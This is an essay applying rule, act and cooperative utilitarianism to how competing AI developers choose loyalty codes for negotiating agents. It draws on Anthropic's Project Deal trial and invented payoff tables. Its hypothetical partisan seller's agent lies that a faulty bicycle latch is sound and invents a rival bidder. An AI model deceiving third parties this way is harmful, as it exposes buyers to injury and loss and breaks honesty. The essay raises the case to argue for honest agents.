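# Cooperative utilitarianism and the loyalty codes of competing AI developers

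## The developer's choice of a loyalty code

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out someone's tasks with little supervision. It may write to strangers, compare offers and agree prices. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Anyone else it affects is a third party, including people who have their own agents. The agent's loyalty code is the set of instructions and trained dispositions that determine how much it favours its principal over third parties.

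Companies that develop AI agents choose the loyalty codes their agents follow, and they do not all choose the same one. Because the agents interact, the results of one company's choice depend partly on what the others have chosen. Consequentialist moral theories, which judge conduct solely by its results, give several answers to what a company in that position ought to do. These answers can differ when some of the other companies will not cooperate.

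### Two agents and a bicycle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a small example of agents meeting in a market. In December 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend and had a model interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market side by side, and in the one whose deals the employees carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one version, a seller's agent suggested $75 for a folding bicycle that was about ten years old and needed repair. The buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. Researchers had already staged similar bargaining over real consumer products in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), with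 one language model as buyer and another as seller, to forecast the risks of leaving such decisions to agents.

Both agents in the bicycle sale ran on Anthropic's models. Suppose the seller's agent and the buyer's agent come from different developers, and the bicycle has a latch that sometimes gives way under a rider, a defect that photographs don't show. The buyer's agent asks whether the latch is sound. Under a moderate code, the seller's agent may open with a high price and keep the seller's lowest price to itself, but it answers truthfully about the latch. Under a partisan code, it says the latch is fine and perhaps invents a rival bidder to hurry the buyer. A partisan buyer's agent might claim a budget of $40 when the buyer has $100. The lie about the latch earns the seller perhaps $20 and could leave the buyer with a broken wrist, so a principal's gain can be much smaller than the third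 party's loss.

### How a developer installs a code

A developer sets a model's loyalty code mainly through training, which adjusts the model's internal parameters over a very large number of examples until some kinds of response become likely and others rare. A written document can guide this process. Anthropic says its own document, *Claude's Constitution*, plays a crucial role in training. Under it, the model acts on behalf of its principals and gives weight to their instructions, while for other people it gives weight only to their interests. When the model negotiates for one person against an agent representing another, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests, which is close to the moderate code.

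After training, a business that builds a product on a model can give it further instructions through a system prompt, text that the model receives before each conversation begins. Users then add their own requests. In Anthropic's scheme, the business can change the model's default behaviour only within bounds that the developer sets, and users can change it only within bounds that the business allows. The developer's choice therefore limits everyone else's, but Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that the model's behaviour may not always match the document.

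The trial among Anthropic's employees offers some evidence on how much the last layer matters. Some participants asked for friendly bargaining, while others told their agents to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. After Anthropic controlled for those prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on what sellers received. They also had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

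The choice of model had a clearer effect. In two of the four versions, each participant's agent was randomly assigned to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One seller's bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, an Opus agent obtained $2.68 more as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer. The median price in the market was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

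Opus and Haiku differ in ability, and nobody had trained either of them to be more partisan than the other, so these figures do not measure what a partisan code would earn. The participants were also colleagues, and Anthropic had not designed the market to be especially competitive. The trial does make it plausible that people whose agents get the worse deal often fail to notice. If so, customer complaints would be a weak check on a developer who chose the partisan code.

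### Why an impartial developer might want loyal agents

Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, counts a benefit or harm to one individual the same as an equal benefit or harm to anyone else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). A developer who accepts this might seem to have no reason to build loyal agents, such as a seller's agent that cares more about the seller than about the buyer. This is an old difficulty. Most people believe they owe more to their friends, families and fellow citizens than to strangers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* notes that critics of consequentialism often appeal to such special obligations because they doubt the theory can accommodate them.

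The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), gave an answer that is compatible with impartiality. He argued that states' duties to their own citizens are "distributed general duties", by which he meant that everyone has duties towards everyone, and a community fulfils them better if it assigns particular people to particular protectors. His example is a swimmer in trouble off a crowded beach. If hundreds of bathers rush in to help, they get in one another's way and several people may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the general duty of rescue falls on the lifeguard as a special duty, and the others do best to keep clear. The lifeguard may be appointed for being a strong swimmer, but the special duty comes from the appointment.

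Goodin gives several reasons why dividing a general duty can serve everyone better. Specialists work more efficiently. Nobody can take in enough information about many cases at once, so a hospital patient fares better with one doctor than with an equal share of every doctor's time. Some institutions, such as the adversarial trial, also presuppose that each person has an advocate.

The point about information carries over most easily to AI agents. An agent in the employees' market had information, from an interview of under ten minutes, about what its principal hoped to sell and at what price. It had nothing comparable about the other 68 people, so trying to serve all of them equally would have been largely guesswork. People would also have had less reason to disclose their lowest price to an agent that might pass it to the buyer for the sake of fairness. *Two approaches to stakeholder identification*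 (2004) also provides a precedent for the step from states to companies. It sets out an "assignment approach" to corporate responsibilities, on which these responsibilities are pragmatic rules derived from general moral considerations.

Goodin's defence of loyalty is conditional. Special duties take all their moral force from general ones, so general considerations can override them, at least at the margins or in exceptional circumstances. A state does wrong if it injures another state's citizens, even though it has no special duty to promote their welfare. The defence also depends on everyone having a competent protector with enough resources to do the job. Lawyers may press their clients' cases as hard as they can, Goodin writes, if and only if everyone has legal representation. A person without a protector becomes the responsibility of all the others together.

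Markets for AI agents can easily fail to meet those conditions. A buyer facing a strong agent may haggle in person or send a weak agent. In the employees' market, deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus acted for both sides. The comparison with lawyers is also shaky because a courtroom has a judge and rules of evidence, whereas Anthropic concluded after its market trial that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist. Goodin's argument thus gives an impartial developer good reason to build agents that take their principal's side, but much less reason to build agents that deceive the other side. And since it justifies a whole system of protectors, it does not settle how far one developer should restrain its agents when others have not.

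### Three theories of what a developer ought to do

Under act consequentialism, an act is wrong if and only if some available alternative would have had better results. A developer acts rightly if it installs the loyalty code that does the most good, given what the other developers do.

Under rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. On this view, a developer acts rightly by installing the loyalty code that would do the most good if nearly all developers accepted it. Rule consequentialists disagree about how many count as "nearly all".

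The philosopher Donald Regan proposed cooperative utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). It holds that each agent ought to join whoever else is cooperating and help produce the best results the group can achieve, given how everyone outside it behaves. A developer that follows it identifies the other developers who are willing and able to cooperate, works out the best combination of loyalty codes for the group, and installs its own code from that combination.

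Regan uses "agent" for anyone who acts, and here the agents are the developers, who choose the loyalty codes. He leaves open which results are good, and by "utilitarianism" he means roughly what later writers call consequentialism. He compares theories by what happens when people satisfy them, meaning that they do what the theory requires. The results may be different when people only accept a theory or try to follow it.

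Regan also concedes that the theories tend to converge in practice. Act utilitarians appeal to rules of thumb and the power of example, and rule utilitarians adjust their ideal rules to how people actually behave. He thinks utilitarians of different kinds can be certain that they disagree about what to do only in artificial examples, or in realistic ones with carefully stipulated consequences. Comparing the theories for AI developers requires such an example.

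### Four developers and two codes

Four developers, A, B, C and D, supply all the agents in a market, in equal shares. Each installs one of two codes and gets exactly the behaviour it intends, though real training is less reliable. An agent with the moderate code serves its principal but does not deceive or exploit third parties. An agent with the partisan code presses every advantage for its principal.

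The total value of the outcome is the sum of the benefits and harms to everyone, in arbitrary units. A developer's profit gets no more weight than any other benefit. The total depends only on how many of the four developers install the moderate code. All the values are invented. The four developers form six pairs whose agents may meet, and the two middle columns of the table count these pairs.

| Developers with the moderate code | Pairs with two moderate codes | Pairs with one moderate and one partisan code | Total value |
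|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 20 |

With four partisan codes, nobody trusts what an agent says, so buyers insist on inspections and deposits. Many small deals fall through as a result, but the remaining trade is still worth 8.

If a single developer changes to the moderate code, the total drops to 4. Its agents give accurate answers, receive false ones, and do not bluff in return. Deception now benefits the partisan agents more, so they do more of it. Their principals gain, but less than the moderate developer's principals lose, as with the bicycle latch. A second moderate developer raises the total only to 6. The two can deal honestly with each other, but they are only one of the six pairs of developers, and four of the other pairs still match a moderate developer with a partisan one.

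Three moderate developers are enough to make honest dealing worthwhile. Half of the pairs are then honest, and the principals of the three can do most of their business with one another and treat the fourth developer's agents with caution. The total rises to 14. With four moderate developers it reaches 20, because inspections and deposits are no longer needed. As the developers adopt the moderate code one by one, the total changes by −4, +2, +8 and +6. The number of honest pairs helps explain this pattern, but no formula derives the totals from it.

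If all four developers were willing to cooperate, the best joint pattern would be easy to find. But suppose D will install the partisan code whatever the others do. A must then treat D's code as fixed, and the total of 20 is impossible. A, B and C can still bring about any of the other four totals, from 4 to 14. Or suppose C and D will both install the partisan code whatever happens. Then only the totals 8, 4 and 6 are possible, and which one results depends on A and B alone. Which code should A install in each case?

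## Rule consequentialism: one code for every developer

A rule consequentialist can answer that question without knowing what C and D will do. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the philosopher Brad Hooker asks which code would be best for nearly everyone to have, and holds people to that code even where many others ignore it. For the four developers, this means comparing a market where moderate codes are widespread with one where partisan codes are, then telling A, B, C and D to adopt whichever kind of code has the better results.

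### How Hooker compares codes

In Hooker's formula, the best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Hooker sets the overwhelming majority at 90 per cent. Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off. If several codes tie, the one closest to conventional morality determines what is wrong.

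Holly Smith explains in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* (2010) that people who have internalised a code in Hooker's sense are disposed to follow it, to feel guilty when they break it, and to resent others who break it, and they believe that these dispositions are justified. They may still break the code by mistake or under temptation.

Nobody can know exactly what a code would bring about, so Hooker uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker 2020) gives the example of an act with a 40 per cent chance of a result worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2.

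The total value of a code includes the burden of teaching it. Hooker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a simple code, worth *n* once people accept it, with a more complicated and demanding one, worth *n* + 5. If teaching the simple code subtracts 1 and teaching the demanding code subtracts 7, the simple code scores higher, at *n* − 1 against *n* − 2. Hooker assumes that the code is taught to children who have not yet learned any moral code. Otherwise a society's existing sexist rules would have an advantage, because people brought up on them would find them hard to give up.

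Hooker designed his test for all of humanity, so applying it to four companies is an adaptation. Training a model takes the place of teaching a child, and a code with many exceptions would presumably cost more to instill than a simple one. By Hooker's reasoning, a developer that had already built its business around partisan agents could not count the cost of converting that business against the moderate code.

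### Why everyone gets the same code

An act consequentialist might recommend different ways of making decisions to people in different circumstances. Hooker calls that approach "individualist" and his own "collectivist", because he looks for the rules that would be best for everyone to share. He sees morality as a "shared, collective enterprise" and wants rules that could be public knowledge. Developer A therefore can't justify having its own code by arguing that its position is unusual.

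Mutual assurance is another reason for a common code. People are biased towards themselves, and everyone knows it. Hooker argues that if people knew others would lie, steal or break promises whenever they convinced themselves it would do more good, people would have to spend much of their time and money on protection and would hardly believe anything they heard. Inspections and deposits are a cost of this kind in the market with four partisan codes. The Stanford entry notes that philosophers disagree about whether trust would break down among people who made every decision by calculating the overall good.

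Nearly all consequentialists agree that people should make everyday decisions by following rules such as "don't lie". Hooker, unlike act consequentialists, holds that the rules also determine which acts are wrong. An act consequentialist running one of the four companies might train its agents never to lie because that policy has the best results, but would have to change the policy if it stopped having the best results.

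Hooker's main argument, however, starts from people's considered convictions about right and wrong rather than from the aim of producing as much good as possible. He thinks a moral theory is justified if its basic principle fits those convictions and gives them an impartial basis, and that rule consequentialism does this better than its rivals. This matters whenever following the best code does less good than breaking it. Hooker can consistently insist on keeping a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, whereas someone who began with an overriding duty to maximise the good could not. He thinks most people's convictions support him.

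The code Hooker expects to come out best forbids injuring people, stealing, breaking promises and lying. It also requires some partiality towards friends and one's own children. Children need someone who knows them well to take lasting responsibility for them, so Hooker includes a rule that parents should do this for their own children, even when the same effort would help strangers more. This argument resembles Goodin's case for assigning people to particular protectors. Because Hooker's code combines special attention to some people with a ban on lying to others, it is much closer to the moderate code than to the partisan one.

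### Ninety per cent and the disaster rule

Hooker does not compare codes by supposing that everybody accepts them, because the best code for such a world could omit rules that the real world needs. If everyone had fully internalised rules against violence and theft and always obeyed them, rules about punishment would do no good, but teaching them would still take effort. The best code would therefore leave them out, and so would give people in the real world no guidance on how to treat offenders. Likewise, a code for a market in which every agent is honest would not need instructions for checking a stranger's claims.

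Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, describe the 90 per cent figure as a compromise. It is high enough to preserve the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society, but low enough that the problems caused by people who don't accept the rules still matter. They admit that these two considerations do not single out 90 per cent.

One rule in Hooker's code overrides the others. It requires people to prevent disasters, even if they have to lie or break a promise to do so. For example, an agent that ordinarily keeps its principal's secrets might have to warn a buyer that a bicycle's brakes are likely to fail on a steep hill. The sacrifice the rule can demand over a person's life is limited, though Hooker describes the limit only as "significant". The rule is much narrower than a duty to do whatever has the best results. It would permit breaking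 a minor promise to save a life, but not to make things slightly better. According to Smith, Hooker uses "disaster" only for large losses of well-being and otherwise leaves the word vague.

### The four developers at each acceptance rate

Applying the test to the four developers requires knowing what those who reject a code will do instead. If they always install the partisan code, the moderate code produces the totals already given for four, three, two and one moderate developers. The total for the partisan code is then always 8, because developers install it whether they accept or reject it.

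| Developers who accept the code under test | Total if it is the moderate code | Total if it is the partisan code |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |

Ninety per cent of four developers is 3.6, and the moderate code does better whether we round that to three or four. The burden of teaching the codes could reverse this result only if it were large. With three acceptors, teaching the moderate code would have to reduce utility by at least 6 more than teaching the partisan one to eliminate the moderate code's advantage. If it doesn't, all four developers ought to install the moderate code, and any that installs the partisan code acts wrongly.

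When D alone refuses, A, B and C follow this advice, install the moderate code and produce 14, the best total still available. When C and D both refuse, A and B follow the same advice and produce 6. They have done nothing wrong by Hooker's standard, even though they could have produced a total of 8 by installing the partisan code themselves.

### Fixed and variable rates

Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that nothing so important in morality should depend on an arbitrary choice, such as testing codes at 90 per cent acceptance rather than 99, 75 or 25. He also argued that a code chosen for one rate may suit other rates badly. If 90 per cent of people accept good rules, preaching to the rest seems arrogant, so the best code would forbid it, but preaching might be a necessary evil if only 60 per cent accept them.

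Ridge's alternative, variable-rate rule utilitarianism, ranks codes by their average expected value across all levels of acceptance. In the example, the moderate code averages (20 + 14 + 6 + 4) ÷ 4 = 11, and the partisan code averages 8. Including the case where nobody accepts the code being tested would not change the order, because both codes score 8 in that case. The moderate code therefore also ranks first on Ridge's test, and A and B still end up with 6.

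Hooker and Fletcher reply that the choice of a single rate does little harm if the resulting rules have plausible implications. They think Hooker's code can handle Ridge's preacher. If preaching would improve other people's conduct, and nothing else would help more, the ordinary duty to do good for others already requires it, up to the limit on self-sacrifice.

Hooker and Fletcher also argue that one extreme result can distort an average. Suppose one code is worth 100 at each of three acceptance rates, while another is worth 323 at full acceptance and −10 at the other two. The second code wins, by 101 to 100, although it is much worse at two of the three rates. The moderate code's victory is a milder case, because its advantage with three and four acceptors outweighs its disadvantage with one and two. Hooker and Fletcher also object that comparing just three codes at every whole percentage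 would take about 300 calculations. Four developers would require far fewer, but an extreme result could still distort the average.

Smith considers a third test, which ranks each code by the best results it produces at any acceptance rate. She points out that a generation choosing what to teach can influence how many people accept a code, and that the burden of converting the last few people may outweigh the benefit. The moderate code wins on this test too, with a best score of 20 against 8.

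Smith then argues that all these tests share a serious defect, because a code's value at any acceptance rate below 100 per cent depends on what the people who reject it do. Someone who rejects a rule that debtors must repay every debt might repay all but the most ruinous debts, repay double, or murder the creditor. In one of her examples, one of two people accepts the code being tested. The first of two codes scores lower than the second (160 against 175) if the other person acts from self-interest, but higher (80 against 70) if that person follows the prevailing morality. She sees no principled way to choose between such assumptions.

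Her objection also applies to the developers. Suppose those who reject the partisan code install the moderate one instead. The partisan code's totals for four, three, two and one acceptors become 8, 4, 6 and 14. The two codes now tie with two acceptors, and with one acceptor the moderate code's total is lower by 10 rather than 4. The partisan code's average happens to remain 8, but other invented values could easily have changed which code wins.

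Some rule consequentialists ask which code it would be best to teach to everyone, knowing that some will reject it, so they don't have to fix an acceptance rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as an advantage. For the developers, it means forecasting how many would accept a code instead of choosing an arbitrary rate. If teaching the moderate code were equally likely to persuade all four developers or only two, its expected value would be 13. If it were certain to persuade only two, its value would be 6, and teaching the partisan code would be better.

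### The ideal-world objection

The case of A and B is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the ideal-world objection. If everyone accepted a rule against all violence, there would be very little violence, but in a world with violent people, the same rule would forbid defending their victims. *The ideal worlds objection* (Rumbold, 2024) surveys replies to the problem, which also affects some versions of Kantian ethics and contractualism.

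Some rule consequentialists test codes at less than full acceptance to avoid judging them by how they would work in an ideal world. Abelard Podgorski argues in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (2018) that this leaves the underlying mistake in place, which is to judge what one person should do by comparing worlds that the person cannot bring about, whether or not those worlds are ideal.

Podgorski imagines devices that do nothing until some exact condition holds, and then cause enormous good or harm. One device showers the world with benefits if 90 per cent of people accept an unconditional rule to do a jumping jack at noon. Another destroys the universe if anyone does a jumping jack while fewer than 90 per cent accept the rule. Hooker's test would select the rule, but anyone who followed it when too few people accepted it would destroy the universe. Adding an exception for preventing disasters doesn't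 help, because Podgorski can stipulate that the benefits come only if people accept the rule without exceptions.

The same problem arises with the four developers, without any strange devices. Suppose D refuses the moderate code, and that all four adopting it would have been worth 5 rather than 20. This changes no outcome that A, B and C can bring about, and they can still produce 14. But the moderate code's average drops to 7.25, so Ridge's test now selects the partisan code, which gives them 8. Rounding Hooker's 3.6 up to four has the same effect.

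Parfit's solution was to require rules that do best at every rate of acceptance. Neither the moderate nor the partisan code meets that condition, and Podgorski doubts that any code generally would. He also sees a danger in giving decisive weight to the results of obeying a rule in one's actual circumstances. Whenever a rule required an act with worse results than another available act, an exception for those circumstances would improve the rule. A theory that judged rules by the results of compliance would then require the same acts as act consequentialism.

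Caleb Perl, in *Solving the ideal worlds problem* (2021), tries to do without imaginary worlds. He credits each rule with the actual good and bad results of the acts it classifies as right. A rule requiring fair trials gets credit for the trust that real trials create, while a rule permitting officials to frame innocent people does not. This raises a difficulty if all four developers now use partisan codes, because there is no moderate code whose results could count in its favour.

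Perl answers such worries by arguing that rules must be general. The relevant rule might concern deceiving people for a client's benefit, a practice with a long record outside AI. That record may well favour honesty, but it would help A and B only if the rule could also take account of how many others were cooperating. In *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, Perl separately argues that one of two kinds of ideal-world objection assumes its own conclusion.

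Suikkanen (2024, *Moral Philosophy and Politics*) gives the ideal code a smaller role. On this view, people should do whatever has the best results, but acting on a rule from the ideal code can itself make the result better from the point of view of the person acting, if doing so expresses a genuine virtue. Honesty may or may not be worth more to A than the 2 units everyone loses because of it. Suikkanen acknowledges that the theory comes close to act consequentialism if such virtue counts for little, and to pure rule consequentialism if it counts for a great deal.

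### Clauses for partial compliance

A rule consequentialist's first reply on behalf of A and B is that a good code's requirements would depend on what other developers do. It might require a developer to install the moderate code if at least two others do, and the partisan code otherwise. Since C and D refuse, neither A nor B would have two moderate partners, so both would install the partisan code and the total would be 8.

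Ridge expected the best code to contain clauses of this sort, in broad terms such as "when most people accept the rules". Parfit favoured a rule against making sacrifices that do no good at all. Hooker is more reluctant. Hooker and Fletcher hold that rules should refer to other people's compliance only to discourage free riding, by saying that nobody has to show kindness or self-denying restraint towards those who refuse to do the same in return. That wording doesn't fit the developers well, because C is the one refusing to restrain its agents, but the person whom A's agent would deceive is often C's customer, who may have had no say in C's decision.

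Hooker also counts the drawbacks of exceptions. The more exceptions a rule contains, the harder it is to teach and the easier it is for people to persuade themselves that one applies. A developer tempted by partisan profits could readily conclude that too few of its competitors were cooperating.

Smith raises a deeper difficulty with a case of three factories on a river. The river stays healthy if at most one factory discharges its waste, but burning the waste costs more. A conditional code requires each owner to burn waste if exactly one of the others is discharging, and to discharge in every other case. All three owners obey the code if they all discharge, which pollutes the river, but also if one discharges and two burn, which keeps it healthy. Universal acceptance of the code can therefore lead to two outcomes of very different value, and Smith concludes that the code has no definite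 value to compare with that of its rivals. She first made this argument in 1974, and Regan put it in more general terms in 1980.

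## Act consequentialism, and Regan's proof about theories that judge only acts

Act consequentialism, like Smith's river code, makes each agent's duty depend on what others do. Regan argued that act consequentialism shares the code's weakness, and that no theory of the same general type can avoid it without giving up something else consequentialists want.

### The case for the best reply

Suppose B, C and D have installed the partisan code and nothing A does will change that. Hooker's theory still requires A to install the moderate code, which lowers the total from 8 to 4. Act consequentialism requires A to install the partisan code, the better of A's two options. Regan thinks the best argument for act consequentialism has always been a rhetorical question: shouldn't an agent always do the act that has the best consequences in the circumstances?

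The circumstances include what the other developers do and how they would react to A. If B would copy whatever A did, A would have to compare the results of two developers changing their codes rather than one. In the running example, nobody's choice affects anybody else's, so A's duty depends only on how many of the other three install the moderate code. If none of them does, A should install the partisan code, for a total of 8 rather than 4. Otherwise A should install the moderate code, for a total of 6 rather than 4 if one other developer installs it, 14 rather than 6 if two do, and 20 rather than 14 if all three do.

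Regan treats act consequentialism as an objective theory, so the facts determine whether a developer satisfies it, whatever the developer believes. A developer can therefore violate the theory by misjudging its rivals, even after studying them carefully, or satisfy it by guessing correctly.

### Whiff and Poof

Regan's central case has two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other. The table shows the total value of each outcome.

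| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

What act consequentialism requires of Whiff depends on what Poof does. If both push, each satisfies the theory, because not pushing would reduce the total from 10 to 0. If neither pushes, each still satisfies it, because pushing alone would reduce the total from 6 to 0. In the second case, both have done everything the theory requires of them, but the result is 4 units worse than they could have achieved. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had published an essentially identical example in 1965.

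Regan calls a theory indeterminate when everyone can satisfy it through several patterns of behaviour whose consequences differ in value. This problem is different from the common complaint that act consequentialism is hard to apply, because Whiff and Poof can apply the theory without mistakes and still end up with an outcome worth 6.

The four developers are in the same position. All four satisfy act consequentialism if they all install the moderate code, for a total of 20, and also if they all install the partisan code, for a total of 8. In any mixture, at least one developer could raise the total by switching. If D will install the partisan code whatever happens, A, B and C satisfy the theory if all three install the moderate code, for a total of 14. They also satisfy it if all three install the partisan code, for a total of 8, because any one of them that switched alone would lower the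 total to 4.

If C and D both refuse, A and B satisfy act consequentialism by both installing the partisan code, for a total of 8. They also satisfy it by both installing the moderate code, for a total of 6, because the total would fall to 4 if only one of them switched. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that A and B will avoid the result that Hooker's theory led them to.

### Why not simply push?

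Most people's first reaction is that Whiff and Poof should obviously push. J. L. Mackie, defending act utilitarianism in 1973, argued that agents with goodwill, simple rationality and knowledge of each other's rationality and goodwill would act "as if their choices were concerted". Regan agrees that pushing is sensible, but points out that Mackie's argument never uses the act-utilitarian principle. If Poof doesn't push, the principle requires Whiff not to push either. Because the theory is objective, this holds even if Whiff had every reason to expect Poof to push.

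Another defence appeals to symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so the theory must require the same act of both, and if they must act alike, it is better that both push. Regan replies with a second case in which the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. By the same reasoning, both should push, but then neither satisfies act consequentialism, because either could raise the total to 4 by not pushing. Both satisfy the theory only if they act differently. J. J. C. Smart suggested that in such cases each agent should randomise, using the odds that would be best if everyone used them. Here each would push with a probability of four in five, and the expected total would be 3.2, which is still less than 4.

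A third defence relies on probability. If Whiff knows nothing about Poof, he might treat Poof as equally likely to push or not push. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has an expected value of 3, so both agents push. Regan objects that this works only because of the particular numbers. Suppose the total is 5, rather than 0, when Whiff pushes alone. By the same reasoning Whiff still pushes, but Poof doesn't, because he expects 5.5 from not pushing and 5 from pushing. They end up with 5, which is less than if both had pushed or neither had.

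In the developers' case, which code has the higher expected total depends on how likely A thinks its rivals are to install the moderate code. If A gives each rival an even chance of doing so, independently of the others, the moderate code has an expected total of 10.5 for A's choice, against 6.5 for the partisan code. If A puts each rival's chance at only one in five, the partisan code has the higher expected total, about 6.3 against 5.9. Four developers with equally low expectations would all install the partisan code, and each would have made the best reply to the others' choices.

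Whiff might also reason that Poof is an act utilitarian, so Poof will push if Whiff pushes and won't if Whiff doesn't. Whiff could then choose between outcomes worth 10 and 6. This reasoning assumes that Poof would satisfy the theory whatever Whiff did, which is a stronger assumption than that Poof satisfies it given what Whiff actually does. Nothing in the case supports the stronger assumption. If it held for both agents, each one's choice would determine the other's, even though they choose separately and cannot communicate.

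### Promises, examples and shares of the credit

Regan argues that even if Whiff and Poof could agree beforehand to push, the agreement need not help. Whiff should keep it if Poof does, and otherwise break it. Both therefore satisfy act consequentialism if they both keep the agreement, but also if they both break it. The same would be true of a pledge by the four developers to install the moderate code. If the other three ignored the pledge, a developer that honoured it would reduce the total from 8 to 4.

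Replying to D. H. Hodgson, an earlier critic of act utilitarianism, Mackie and Peter Singer argued that an agreement can work if it has even the slightest effect on what people expect. If Whiff becomes a little more confident that Poof will push, Whiff has more reason to push, which gives Poof more reason to push, and so on. Regan accepts that act utilitarians may be able to make useful agreements, but he argues that they may not, because whether an agreement changes anyone's expectations depends on further facts, such as whether people generally keep agreements. A utilitarian could answer that Whiff should keep his word to strengthen the general practice of promise-keeping. That is a good reason if the practice already exists, but keeping one promise does little to strengthen it if almost everyone ignores promises.

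*Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post on Regan's book, drew a related objection from a reader. The reader argued that agents who can communicate do best to propose pushing and then push, and that agents who can't communicate may have acted quite appropriately even though things turned out badly. The post's author replied that both agents might perversely leave their buttons alone after a friendly conversation, and each would still have satisfied act utilitarianism. The author also considered a version of the theory that tells agents to maximise expected value. Two agents who each know only that the other satisfies such a theory still have no assurance of reaching 10.

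A developer might hope to lead by example. Regan discusses that hope using a case from Gerald Barnes, in which 1,000 people live under a dictator. If 500 rise up spontaneously, the dictator falls. If fewer do, the dictator has the rebels executed and nobody gains. When nobody rebels, everybody satisfies act utilitarianism. Jan Narveson answered that somebody should start the revolt by running through the streets with a gun. Regan replies that this works only if other people respond, and that nothing in act utilitarianism ensures they will. Each citizen might wrongly believe that the rest are too selfish to join, or that even a successful revolt would do more harm than good. Even if they all wanted to do what act utilitarianism requires and knew this about one another, one person's example wouldn't necessarily bring out 499 more.

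The total would rise above 8 only if A's example led at least two other developers to follow. If it would, act consequentialism requires A to go first. That depends on B, C and D, and A cannot work it out from its moral theory.

Singer also proposed changing how the theory assigns credit, so that everyone who helps to produce a benefit gets an equal share of the credit for it. Regan describes a benefit worth 110 that requires the participation of 60 people out of 100, each of whom could produce 1 unit by working alone. If 99 are already taking part, the last person's share would be 1.1, so under this proposal that person should join, even though joining adds nothing to the benefit and wastes the 1 unit. If the benefit is instead worth 50 and 59 people are taking part, a sixtieth would get credit for only about 0.83 and so should stay away, even though joining would secure the whole 50. Sharing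 the credit doesn't remove the indeterminacy either, because when nobody is taking part, a person who joined alone would get no credit.

### What act consequentialism never rules out

Other critics had made a more serious accusation, that universal compliance with act utilitarianism would make the best results impossible. They often compared it with the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better for itself by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Regan shows that this accusation is false. Suppose a group is producing the best results it can, and one member is not satisfying act consequentialism. Then that member could improve the total by acting differently, so the group was not producing the best results it could, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, whenever a group does its best, every member satisfies act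 consequentialism.

The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma fails because the prisoners have different aims, while act consequentialists all want to maximize the same total. If each developer had one code that was best for the total whatever the others did, the developers could switch to those codes one at a time from any other combination, and no switch would lower the total. The final combination would therefore be at least as good as any other. Four developers that cared only about the total value could not face a prisoner's dilemma over loyalty codes, though companies competing for profit may well face one.

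The argument also applies to smaller groups within a larger one. If A, B, C and D together are doing the best they can, then so are A and B, given what C and D do. In the running example, act consequentialism therefore permits the acts that produce 20 when all four are free to choose, and those that produce 14 when D refuses. The theory is defective because it also permits acts that produce only 8.

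### Two tests and a stronger one

Regan turns these results into properties that a consequentialist might want any moral theory to have. A theory has PropAU, named after act utilitarianism, if any agent who satisfies the theory in any situation produces the best consequences that agent can produce in that situation. This property reflects the act-consequentialist idea that individuals should make the best of their circumstances. A theory has PropCOP if, whenever all agents satisfy the theory, they are certain to produce the best consequences they could produce together. PropCOP reflects the idea that a good theory should be good for everyone to follow, which is much of the appeal of rule consequentialism.

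Act consequentialism has PropAU by definition, but the case of Whiff and Poof shows that it lacks PropCOP. The name PropCOP comes from Regan's "co-ordinated optimization principle", which requires each agent to do its part in the best pattern for everyone, whether or not the others do theirs. Where there is a single best pattern, that principle has PropCOP. It lacks PropAU, because it would have Whiff push even when Poof doesn't, and A install the moderate code even when A is the only one to do so.

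Neither property covers a case in which some people satisfy a theory and others don't, so Regan defines a stronger one. A theory is adaptable if, in any situation, the agents who satisfy it together produce the best consequences they can as a group, given the behaviour of everyone else. This must hold for any number of agents satisfying the theory, from one to all. As with PropAU, "the behaviour of everyone else" includes how the others would respond if the group could influence them.

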